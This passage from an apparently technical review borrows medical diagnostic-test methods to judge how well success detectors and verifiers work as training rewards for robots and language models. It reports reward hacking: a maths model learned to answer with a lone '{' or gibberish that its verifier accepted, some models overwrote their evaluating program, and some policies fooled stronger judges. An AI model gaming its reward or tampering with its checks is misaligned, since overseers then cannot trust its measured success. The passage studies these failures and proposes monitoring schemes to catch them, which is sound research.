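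**Participants.** Navasardyan and colleagues took the ArmnetBench rollouts of one policy and removed those the operator had called suboptimal. They then drew 150 failures and 150 successes from the remaining 174 and 171. The draw barely changed the mix, so the main risk of bias comes from excluding the suboptimal rollouts, which probably makes the detector look better. Applicability is also a concern because all the rollouts come from one policy and don't cover different stages of its training. In BDV2Fail, the failures are altered versions of successful movements made under human control, with 25 of each of two types, so their mix is not evidence of what a policy in training would do.

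The index test was Gemini, which gave a yes-or-no answer, so there was no numerical cut-off to tune. The model dates from 2025 and the ArmnetBench paper from July 2026, so Gemini is unlikely to have been trained on the ArmnetBench recordings. It received video from three cameras for ArmnetBench, as it might in use, but only the first and last images from one camera for BDV2Fail.

**Target condition.** An operator in the room labelled each ArmnetBench rollout without using Gemini's verdict. Having a second operator label the same rollouts would have shown how often people disagree. BDV2Fail made its failures by altering movements, and it labelled each altered movement a failure. Those labels are reliable if every altered movement did end in failure, but they may not match what an observer would call a failure.

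**Analysis.** Gemini's later run covered every attempt in both sets, which suggests that missing answers had little effect. The numbers of attempts imply margins of roughly ±5 points for ArmnetBench and ±8 for BDV2Fail, before allowing for clustering. These margins make the estimates imprecise but do not bias them. A more serious problem is that the two error rates are not reported separately, because a developer would need both to set a threshold.

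The ArmnetBench score is therefore the better guide, although it is the lower of the two. Neither score supports a claim about a policy in training.

When a study ranks detectors, reviewers can add QUADAS-C, an extension for comparing tests. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes its use for comparing one model with another. A strength of FailBench is that all thirteen detectors judged the same attempts. But some received video and others 32 still frames, and several used their own developers' prompts, so the ranking compares whole systems, including inputs and prompts, rather than just the models.

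Choosing the best performers after seeing the results can also distort a comparison. Newman and Kohn object that the lymph-node study compared the average of the five best algorithms with the average of all eleven time-limited pathologists. Similarly, the detector with the highest of thirteen scores on a FailBench source would probably score lower on new attempts.

Newman and Kohn write that if a test looks poor despite a bias in its favour, readers can believe the result. For example, the best of the thirteen scores on robotic assembly was only 0.60, even though picking the best one inflates it. But weighting the eight failure types equally could have lowered the score, if the rare types are the hardest to detect.

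## Does a more accurate detector train a better policy?

An accuracy study ends before anyone trains a policy with the detector, so it can't show whether lower error rates would make the policy better. Accuracy studies of medical tests have the same limitation. According to *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, better accuracy does not help patients unless it changes their diagnosis and treatment.

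Researchers measure the benefit directly with test-treatment trials, which are phase IV in Sackett and Haynes's scheme. They randomly assign patients to one test or another, treat them according to the results, and compare their health afterwards. Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues (2017), in *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias*, stress that such a trial compares whole pathways of testing and treatment. In one of their examples, doctors tested some patients with indigestion for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and gave those who tested positive treatment to eradicate it. They gave the other patients acid-suppressing drugs without testing them. The trial compared the two groups' symptoms after a year.

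The equivalent for success detectors is to train copies of one policy with different detectors, keep everything else the same, and compare how often the trained policies truly succeed.

### A better test for tuberculosis

For more than a century, laboratories have looked for tuberculosis by examining sputum under a microscope. A newer test, Xpert MTB/RIF, detects the bacterium's DNA. In people with HIV, whose sputum often contains few bacteria, microscopy has an average sensitivity of 43% and Xpert about 79%, according to *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV* (Cuéllar-Nevárez, Linares Morales and colleagues, 2026).

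Di Tanna, Khaki and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Xpert MTB/RIF on clinical outcomes in routine care settings*, pooled five randomized trials comparing the two tests in 8,567 adults. In the three trials with data on deaths over six months, 4.5% of patients died with Xpert and 5.3% with microscopy. The 95% interval for the odds of death ran from 32% lower to 14% higher with Xpert. The large gain in accuracy brought no clear gain in survival, although a gain remains possible. In a secondary analysis of patients with HIV, the death rate was 24% lower with Xpert.

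One likely reason is that doctors did not wait for a positive test. In one of the five trials, more than 40% of patients in both groups had received treatment within eight weeks. *Impact of Xpert MTB/RIF for TB Diagnosis in a Primary Care Clinic* reports that, according to that trial's investigators, doctors quickly treated many patients whose microscopy was negative, which masked any benefit from Xpert. Similarly, a more sensitive detector may add little if the policy already receives enough rewards for its successes.

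A test can also affect health in ways other than through its accuracy. A review by Siontis and colleagues found no overall correlation between a test's effects on doctors' decisions and its effects on patients. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks reply in *Test-treatment RCTs* that the review wrongly assumed tests improve health only through better accuracy.

### Evidence that accuracy helps

Before building RoboReward, Lee and colleagues tested in a simulator whether more accurate grading leads to better policies. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to grade robot attempts from 1 to 5 and saved copies at several stages of training. They measured the average grading error of each copy, and of the original model, on held-out attempts. They then used each model's grades as the reward for reinforcement learning on three manipulation tasks. More accurate models tended to train better policies,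 with a correlation of 0.83.

This is good evidence that improving a given detector improves the policies it trains, but weaker evidence for choosing between detectors from different developers. The copies came from one model family, so they probably shared many weaknesses, and further training may have reduced most of their errors together. They also ranged from an untrained grader to a fully trained one. A correlation across such a wide range can be high even if accuracy is a poor predictor of which of two good detectors will train the better policy.

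Lee and colleagues also tried Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the reward in the robot-arm trials described earlier. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials.

| Reward | Error on RoboReward's benchmark | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human | – | 75% | 90% |

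The more accurate detector trained the better policy on both tasks. On the monkey task, a gap of 10 successes to 2 would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time if the two trained policies were equally good. The gap between RoboReward-8B and human rewards could easily be chance. These calculations account only for chance in the 20 trials, not for how much the policy would differ if training were repeated. With only two detectors and two tasks, the more accurate detector could have trained the better policy for some reason other than its accuracy.

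*Robometer* also compares three trained versions of its reward model, measuring how well each ranks successful attempts above failed ones at the same task. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, they scored 0.63, 0.74 and 0.92. The version that scored 0.92 also trained policies fastest on two simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. Another common measure is whether the predicted reward rises steadily during a successful video. On that measure, the 0.63 version scored higher (0.96) than the 0.74 version (0.90). A developer who relies on offline accuracy therefore has to choose the right measure of it.

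In the same experiment, a policy trained with the best version of Robometer needed only a quarter to a half as much practice as one trained with the simulator's success signal. The simulator's signal makes no errors, so something other than accuracy made Robometer's reward more useful. Robometer rewards partial progress throughout an attempt, while the simulator's signal rewarded only success.

*Robometer* reports that success on a real robot rose from 20% to 85% with its own model and to 55% with the smaller RoboReward model, again in 20 trials. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not rise with RoboReward. Robometer ranked attempts better offline (0.64 against 0.50), but it also gave finer-grained rewards, and each model decided when its own training attempts ended. The advantage may not carry over to other tasks, because in the drawer experiment described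 earlier, Robometer and the larger RoboReward model increased wrong-object failures by about the same amount.

*Grana* (2026) used four reward sources to score the same stored attempts, converted the scores into rewards by one rule, and trained a policy on each set. Sources with lower error on a separate test produced policies that did as well or better on both tasks. The new policies had only 20 trials on one task and 12 on the other. Because training used stored attempts, a policy could not discover new ways to get high rewards without succeeding and then practise them.

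### More accurate verifiers that trained worse models

Some experiments found no such link. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences between behaviours, but they trained similar policies on average across 12 simulated control tasks. This training also used stored data.

The clearest case of a more accurate detector training a worse policy comes from language models. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a two-stage verifier. Hand-written rules checked each answer first. They almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected format, such as 45° when the listed answer was π/4. A language model then rechecked each rejected answer.

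The table gives the second model's accuracy on such answers and the trained model's average score on six mathematics tests. The average score before training was 41.0.

| Second opinion | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| General 1.5-billion-parameter model | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |
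| general-verifier, by another group | 90% | 86% | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning the verifier improved both of its accuracy measures, but the model trained with it turned out worse. After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier jumped while true accuracy fell. The model had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they understate how far accuracy had fallen by the end of training. The same verifier did worse than the rules alone on a second mathematics dataset. On science questions, the model trained with it scored 35.9%, slightly below its score of 36.4% before any training.

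Accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict which verifier would fail. Training with the most accurate verifier in the table produced a good model, and so did training with xVerify-3B-Ia, which had a positive predictive value of 90% and a sensitivity of 78%. The results therefore do not mean that accurate verifiers are generally easier to exploit.

Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers on deliberately meaningless or manipulative answers. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 35% of answers that opened with a manipulative phrase, up from 22% before fine-tuning. xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives a verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted almost none. This test also only partly predicted what happened in training. The general model accepted 24% of answers consisting of empty symbols, but the model being trained never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger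 model would have done so.

### Low error and high regret

Luo and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to high regret. Regret is the true reward lost by optimizing the wrong thing. If $V(\pi)$ is a policy's expected true reward, $\pi^*$ the policy that maximizes it, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximizes the detector's reward, then

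$$\text{regret} = V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi)$$

An invented example shows how error and regret can diverge. Half the recordings in a test set are successes, with a true reward of 1, and half are failures, with a true reward of 0. One recording in a thousand shows a rare type of failure.

| | Score for successes | Score for ordinary failures | Score for the rare failure | Average error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
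| Detector A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Detector B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |

Detector A's error is one-eighth of Detector B's. But if the policy can reliably produce any of these outcomes, it will always fail after being trained fully against Detector A and always succeed after being trained fully against Detector B. AUROC, which depends only on ranking, favors Detector B, but only by 1.000 to 0.998.

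A guarantee requires a limit on the largest error, not the average. Suppose the detector's score is within δ of the true reward on every rollout the policy could produce, and let $\hat V$ be the expected score. Then

$$V(\pi^*) \le \hat V(\pi^*) + \delta \le \hat V(\hat\pi) + \delta \le V(\hat\pi) + 2\delta$$

so regret is at most 2δ. The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest expected score of any policy. No test set can establish δ for rollouts it does not contain.

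### When offline accuracy should predict the result

Offline accuracy is most informative when the test recordings resemble what the policy will learn from. This is easiest when the detector filters or scores a fixed set of recordings, as in *Grana*, because researchers can label a random sample of that set. In online training, the policy keeps producing new recordings, which may differ from those in the test set. In the mathematics experiment, for example, the test answers came from ordinary models, which would rarely reply with a lone bracket.

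Accuracy is also a better guide to which detector will train the better policy if the detectors differ mainly in how many errors they make, not in which kind. This may be true of successive copies of one model, but often won't be true of two detectors with different training data. The accuracy measure also has to count the errors that matter for training. Average error on a five-point scale gives the same penalty for grading a success 4 as for grading a near miss 5, but only the second error can teach a policy to stop short of completing the task.

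Short training is safer for the same reason that weak optimization was safer in the peg example. In the mathematics experiment, a comparison that ended at 400 steps would not have shown the collapse.

### A minimal outcome trial

A trial comparing two detectors needs at least three arms, one for each detector and a control in which the policy trains on true outcomes from a simulator or a person. The control shows what the algorithm can achieve with correct rewards. In the monkey task, human rewards raised success to 75%, so the task can be learned, and the 10% success with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was due to its rewards. Zhang's comparison of leaky and strict program tests had this structure, with the strict tests as an approximate control.

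All arms of the experiment should use the same starting policy, algorithm, training budget and scenes. If one detector gives a score at every step and the other gives only a final verdict, researchers can convert the step scores to a final verdict to isolate the effect of accuracy, or leave both outputs as they are to compare the complete reward systems.

The unit of analysis is the training run, because rollouts from one trained policy are not independent tests of the detector. With $n$ runs per arm, $m$ evaluation trials per run, a true success rate $p$ and a standard deviation between runs of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, the standard error of an arm's average success rate is

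$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)}$$

Suppose the success rate $p$ is 50% on average and has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. The standard error is 11 points for one run with 100 trials and 7 points for five runs with 20 trials each. With only one run, adding trials cannot reduce the standard error below 10 points.

Three runs per arm are too few for some tests to reach the conventional 0.05 significance level. An exact permutation test calculates how often randomly reassigning the runs to the two arms would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per arm there are only 20 possible assignments, so the lowest two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The minimum falls to 0.03 with four runs per arm and to 0.008 with five.

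Researchers should count harmful failures as well as successes. In the drawer experiment, success rates did not clearly differ between Robometer and the simulator's reward, so a trial that measured only success would have missed the extra wrong-object failures. Harmful events are also worth counting when the task succeeds, because a robot can open both the right drawer and the wrong one in the same attempt.

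Medical trials often have flaws that are easier to avoid with robots. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues judged 101 of 103 test-treatment trials to be at risk of bias. Only 21% hid the patient's group from the people assessing outcomes, and many lost patients. Robot experiments can lose data too, because researchers may discard a run that crashes or restart one that looks unpromising, so the analysis should include every run they started. They should also fix the evaluation points in advance, including the end of training, because reporting only the best checkpoint can hide a collapse in performance. Whoever scores the final trials should not know which detector trained the policy. On a real robot, alternating between the policies during evaluation keeps changes in lighting or wear from favouring one of them.

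Such a trial is practical for short tasks. One training run on Robometer's single-stage task took at most 45 minutes, so three groups of five runs would need about 11 hours of robot time, plus 300 evaluation trials (20 per policy).

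## How can a detector be kept valid while the policy changes?

A detector that does well in an outcome trial can still lose accuracy later, because further training keeps changing the failures it has to detect. Medical tests can have a similar problem, even though patients do not optimize against them. Using a test can change which cases it is used on next, and with an infectious disease it can favour the strains that the test misses.

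### A heart scan whose specificity fell

Exercise radionuclide ventriculography measures how well the heart pumps during exercise, and doctors use it to look for coronary artery disease. Its reported specificity was high in early studies and much lower in later ones. In 1983, Rozanski, Diamond and Berman compared earlier and later patients without the disease. At most about half of the later group had a normal scan.

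They found two causes. Doctors had begun to scan people who seemed more likely to be ill. The probability of disease before the scan was 7% in the earlier group and 38% in the later one. The order of the tests had also changed. In the earlier group, 22% had the scan before their angiogram, the X-ray of the arteries that served as the reference standard, compared with 78% in the later group. Doctors were more likely to send patients for an angiogram if their scans were abnormal, so healthy people with normal scans often never entered the data.

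Scanning people who seem more likely to be ill can lower the scan's true specificity by changing the spectrum of cases. Using the scan result to decide who gets an angiogram is partial verification, which lowers only the measured specificity. Horton, Gordon and colleagues, in *Specificity of Exercise Radionuclide Ventriculography*, objected that the data therefore could not show a decline in true specificity. A later review, *Rest and exercise radionuclide angiography for diagnosis*, puts true specificity at about 80%, between the early and late estimates. A robotics team that sees its detector's specificity fall should likewise check whether people have been labelling mostly accepted rollouts before attributing the fall to the detector.

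### A chlamydia strain that two tests could not detect

In 2006, chlamydia cases in the Swedish county of Halland fell unexpectedly by 25%. According to *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology*, Ripa and Nilsson ran samples through both their routine test and a second test that targets a different gene. In 13% of the samples, only the second test was positive. These samples contained a strain that had lost the one short stretch of DNA that the Abbott and Roche tests targeted.

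People with the strain tested negative, went untreated and passed it on. A third common test, from Becton Dickinson, could still detect it, so Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008) could compare counties in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*. The strain made up 20% to 64% of infections in counties that had used the Abbott or Roche tests, and 7% to 19% in counties that had used the Becton Dickinson test. The Abbott and Roche tests could therefore detect at most 36% to 80% of infections in the counties that had used them. About 8,000 cases went undetected in 2006.

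The strain grew no better than others in the laboratory. *The Swedish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* (2011) attributes the strain's rapid spread to the failed diagnoses and to its arrival in a group where infections spread quickly. How much each contributed is unclear.

Abbott and Roche released tests with a second target in 2008. A second target protects against the loss of one stretch of DNA, but tests can fail in other ways. In 2019, Finnish laboratories found samples that a different chlamydia test had missed, probably because the genetic material it detects had changed, according to *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*.

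### Malaria parasites without the hrp2 gene

Most rapid malaria tests detect HRP2, a protein the parasite makes from a gene called *hrp2*. Some parasites have lost the gene. If a clinic treats only patients who test positive, infections with these parasites last longer and spread further. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum Lacking Histidine-Rich Protein* reports on 50 infected patients in Eritrea. The HRP2 test missed every patient whose parasites lacked the gene, which was 81% of those at one hospital and 42% at another.

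Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025) modelled this process in *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*. They estimate that losing the gene makes a parasite slightly less able to spread, and that a quarter of infections with such parasites still test positive because the test reacts to a related protein. Even so, the share of cases missed in the most susceptible regions would grow from 1% to 5% within six years. Testing is not the only cause, since the deletions also emerged in parts of Peru that had never relied on HRP2 tests.

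The World Health Organization (WHO) advises countries to survey patients and to change tests once deletions cause HRP2 tests to miss at least 5% of cases. Cunningham (2025), in *Responding to threat of pfhrp2/3 deletions*, explains this threshold by comparing the errors of the available tests. At around 5%, the HRP2 test may start to miss more infections because of deletions than an older alternative would miss because it was less sensitive.

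The surveys need a reference standard because disagreement between two tests can have several causes. In a survey in South Sudan, presented alongside Cunningham's slides, 14 patients tested negative for HRP2 but positive for another malaria protein. Genetic analysis found the deletions in only two. Most of the others had a different species of malaria or no detectable parasites.

Two years after Eritrea switched tests nationwide, a survey of three zones found *hrp2* deletions in 9.4% of infections, according to *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes*. The survey covered different places from the two hospitals, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the switch reversed the trend. In April 2026, WHO added three alternative tests to its list of approved products (*A significant milestone in the fight against malaria*, 2026). These tests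 detect a protein that the parasite cannot easily do without, according to The Namibian's *WHO approves first malaria treatment for newborns* (2026).

### Where the comparison fails

The two infections spread through false negatives, because a missed infection goes untreated. Training a policy on a detector's verdicts spreads false positives, because the policy is rewarded for failures that the detector accepts. Undetected cases become more common in both situations, but much faster in training. The Swedish strain probably spread for about five years before anyone noticed it, while some verifiers' false-positive rates in the arithmetic experiments described earlier rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps.

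Feedback is also more direct in policy training. A parasite must first lose the gene by chance, and it then benefits from a false negative only if the clinic acts on the result and the patient gets no other treatment. In contrast, the detector labels every rollout, and the learning algorithm immediately adjusts the policy towards whatever the detector accepted.

Researchers first detected malaria parasites without *hrp2* in 2010, 16 years before WHO approved the three alternative tests. Robotics laboratories, however, have better remedies. They can retrain a detector without waiting for a manufacturer or regulator, rescore old recordings with the new detector, and return the policy to a version saved before the problem began.

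### A monitoring scheme

Regular surveys and a preset switching level can be adapted to training, with checks spaced by the amount of training instead of by the calendar:

1. Divide training into intervals, such as every 1,000 rollouts, and save the policy at the end of each.
2. In each interval, draw a random sample of the accepted rollouts and another of the rejected ones. Have people label both without knowing the verdicts, using better evidence than the detector has.
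3. Record the type of each failure, and scale up the counts to allow for the fraction of rollouts labelled.
4. Estimate sensitivity, specificity and the acceptance rate for each type of failure. Report accepted failures both per attempt and per failure.
5. Compare the results with limits written down before training.

The number of accepted failures per attempt measures how often the policy is rewarded for a failed attempt. An operator who relies on the detector to catch failures needs a different figure, the share of failures that it accepts. If the first figure falls while the second rises, as in the tray experiment, the team has reason to keep training but to stop using the detector as an alarm.

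A few good early results are not a reason to stop checking a detector. Gupta and Joshi describe language models that could overwrite the program evaluating them. The models' first attempts to do this failed and became less common, but later attempts succeeded.

### One interval, worked through

Suppose a policy tries to insert a peg 1,000 times, and the detector accepts 600 of these rollouts. People label 100 of the accepted rollouts and 100 of the rejected ones, so each label represents six accepted rollouts or four rejected ones.

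| True outcome | Accepted sample | Rejected sample | Estimated accepted | Estimated rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 80 | 15 | 480 | 60 | 89% |
| Obvious failure | 0 | 66 | 0 | 264 | 0% |
| Near miss | 4 | 18 | 24 | 72 | 25% |
| Camera-hidden failure | 16 | 1 | 96 | 4 | 96% |

The policy succeeded in about 54% of its attempts. The detector's sensitivity is 89%, and its specificity is 340/460, or 74%. It accepted an estimated 120 failures, which is 12% of all attempts and 26% of all failures.

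Suppose that at the first check, the policy succeeded 30% of the time and the detector's specificity was 91%. The detector accepted 330 of 1,000 rollouts, and of the 100 accepted rollouts that were labelled, 18 were failures. Accepted failures therefore made up about 6% of all rollouts and 9% of failures. Both figures are now much higher, although the policy succeeds far more often. Youden's J is still 0.63, so training would probably continue under a rule based only on J or the success rate.

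The most worrying result is that the detector accepts 96% of hidden failures and only 89% of successes, so further training could eventually replace successes with hidden failures. But the 96% is imprecise because it depends on a single rejected hidden failure. If the detector had rejected three, the rate would also have been 89%.

One possible stopping rule is to pause training unless the upper end of the 95% interval for accepted failures is below 10% of attempts. At the first check, the interval ran from about 4% to 9%, so training continued. It now runs from 8% to 17%, so training pauses. Calculating the interval requires labels only for accepted rollouts, because the total number of acceptances is already known.

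This rule requires evidence that the detector is still good enough, whereas WHO's revised survey method looks for evidence that a region has passed the 5% level. The stricter requirement is reasonable for a robot because pausing a training run is usually much less disruptive than changing a country's malaria test. But it also causes false alarms. If the true rate stayed at 6% of attempts and the detector kept accepting a third of rollouts, nearly one check in five would fail by chance. The plan could therefore have the team respond to a failed check by first collecting more labels from the same interval, and return to an earlier policy only if the larger sample confirms the problem.

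A team with a backup detector can run both detectors on the same labelled rollouts. The team can then set the switching level as WHO did, at the point where the current detector's errors would do more harm than the backup's.

### Retraining on new failures

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) made retraining the detector part of the learning algorithm. A user supplies examples of the desired outcome, and a classifier learns to distinguish them from the states that the current policy reaches. The algorithm updates the classifier as the policy changes, so a state that the policy exploits soon becomes a negative example. But the policy's real successes also become negative examples. Singh and colleagues reduced this problem a year later by asking a person for some true labels.

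In more recent work on language models, Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained a judge on short pieces of text it had wrongly accepted. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and retraining prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search found other pieces of text that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time, so a team should expect to repeat the retraining.

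Deliberately choosing which rollouts to label for retraining can work better than labeling a random sample. In another study in the review, a model learned from its own majority answers, and researchers supplied true labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented a collapse when they chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. A robotics team could likewise look for suspicious acceptances to retrain on, as long as it keeps them out of the random sample used to measure the error rates.

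### A second camera or another question

Besides the stricter cut-off and the second camera described earlier, Guan and colleagues tested a third safeguard, which was to ask the detector separately whether the gripper still held the cube. The table shows the policy's final success rate, averaged over five seeds, in three of their eight settings.

| Detector, task and camera | No safeguard | Higher cut-off | Question about the grip | Second camera |
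|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tray, front | 76% | 89% | 84% | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, stacking, front | 91% | 73% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tray, oblique | 85% | 95% | 92% | 96% |

The question about the grip raised success in six of the eight settings but lowered it by 20 points in one. It relied on the same image, so it added another chance of error without adding evidence. The second camera never lowered success by more than half a point, but it requires an extra image and a second query for every rollout that the detector accepts from the first view. Once the policy is good, that is most rollouts. The results therefore do not show that the second camera is the best safeguard for a given number of images and queries.

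A second camera helps only if it shows what is hidden from the first. The example of the new malaria tests suggests choosing evidence that a failure cannot easily imitate. For a peg, this might be a depth sensor in the hole, since a loose peg that looks fully inserted will still not be at the right depth.

### Several detectors with the same blind spot

Combining detectors works best when their errors are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Methods for combining their verdicts recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

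Training a policy against several detectors can make their shared errors a bigger problem. Suppose three detectors use the same camera, and a rollout earns a reward only if all three accept it. Failures that fool just one detector no longer earn a reward, but failures that the camera hides still do, so they become a growing share of the remaining failures. Measuring the combined detector only before training would make it look much safer than it is. Disagreement between detectors can still help a team choose which rollouts to label, but agreement can't replace a label.

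### Limiting the optimization

A team can also restrict how far the policy moves between checks, for example with a KL penalty that it relaxes in stages. The earlier derivation gives a limit on how fast the detector can get worse. There, the false-positive rate $F$ rose at a rate equal to the variance of the acceptance rate across failure types. Acceptance rates lie between 0 and 1, so this variance cannot exceed $F(1-F)$, and

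$$\frac{dF}{d\eta} \le F(1-F)$$

If the optimization strength η rises by $\Delta\eta$, the odds $F/(1-F)$ therefore grow by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta\eta}$. If the false-positive rate starts at 9%, raising η by 0.5 could increase it to at most 14%, and raising η by 3 could increase it to at most about two thirds.

This limit can help a team decide how often to check, but it is only as accurate as the model behind it, which leaves out new kinds of failure and the changes that ordinary learning causes. Guan and colleagues tried to predict their results by assuming that the detector's acceptance rate for each type of failure stayed fixed. In one tray setting, they predicted that 0.3% of the final attempts would end in the failures under study, but 16% did.

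### Training on true outcomes at intervals

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional access to a perfect verifier could rescue training with a flawed one. In their arithmetic experiments, they used the perfect verifier at least once every ten steps and the flawed one otherwise.

For errors that had caused a plateau, using the true reward on every tenth step was mostly enough to keep learning from stalling, though it was slower than with a perfect verifier throughout. For an error that had caused a collapse, occasional true rewards delayed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it took a true reward on every second step.

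In most cases, the model still learned to trigger the error, and the flawed verifier's false-positive rate rose to 100%. The model combined the trigger with correct reasoning. Because the flawed verifier then accepted every answer, the steps that used it provided no learning signal, and the remaining improvement came from the steps with true rewards. A rising true success rate under this scheme is therefore not evidence that the detector has recovered.

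Labelling every tenth batch in a robot training run of 5,040 attempts, the length used in the drawer experiment, would take about 504 labels, and labelling every second batch would take about 2,520. Nobody has shown that the same frequencies would work for robots. The labels would also have to be reliable. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against one language-model judge and gave answers that also fooled the stronger judge researchers used as the standard. A person labelling from only the detector's camera view could be fooled in the same way.

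### Why a retrained detector needs fresh test data

The failures used to retrain a detector cannot show how well it now works, because it may have only learned to recognize those recordings. Failures kept out of retraining also become less informative over time. They came from a policy that had adapted to the old detector, so they include many of that detector's errors but perhaps none of the new one's.

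Reusing a test set also inflates the results. Suppose a team retrains a detector in ten ways, each version has a true specificity of 80%, and the team tests them all on the same 100 failures. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 86% on average. The team would then choose that version and overestimate its specificity by about six points.

In the worked example, the team could set aside half of the 200 labelled rollouts before retraining, keeping recordings of the same scene in the same half. This would leave about ten accepted failures for testing. Even if the retrained detector rejected all ten, it could still accept up to 26% of such failures. The team therefore needs new labels from the next interval, after the policy has trained against the new detector.
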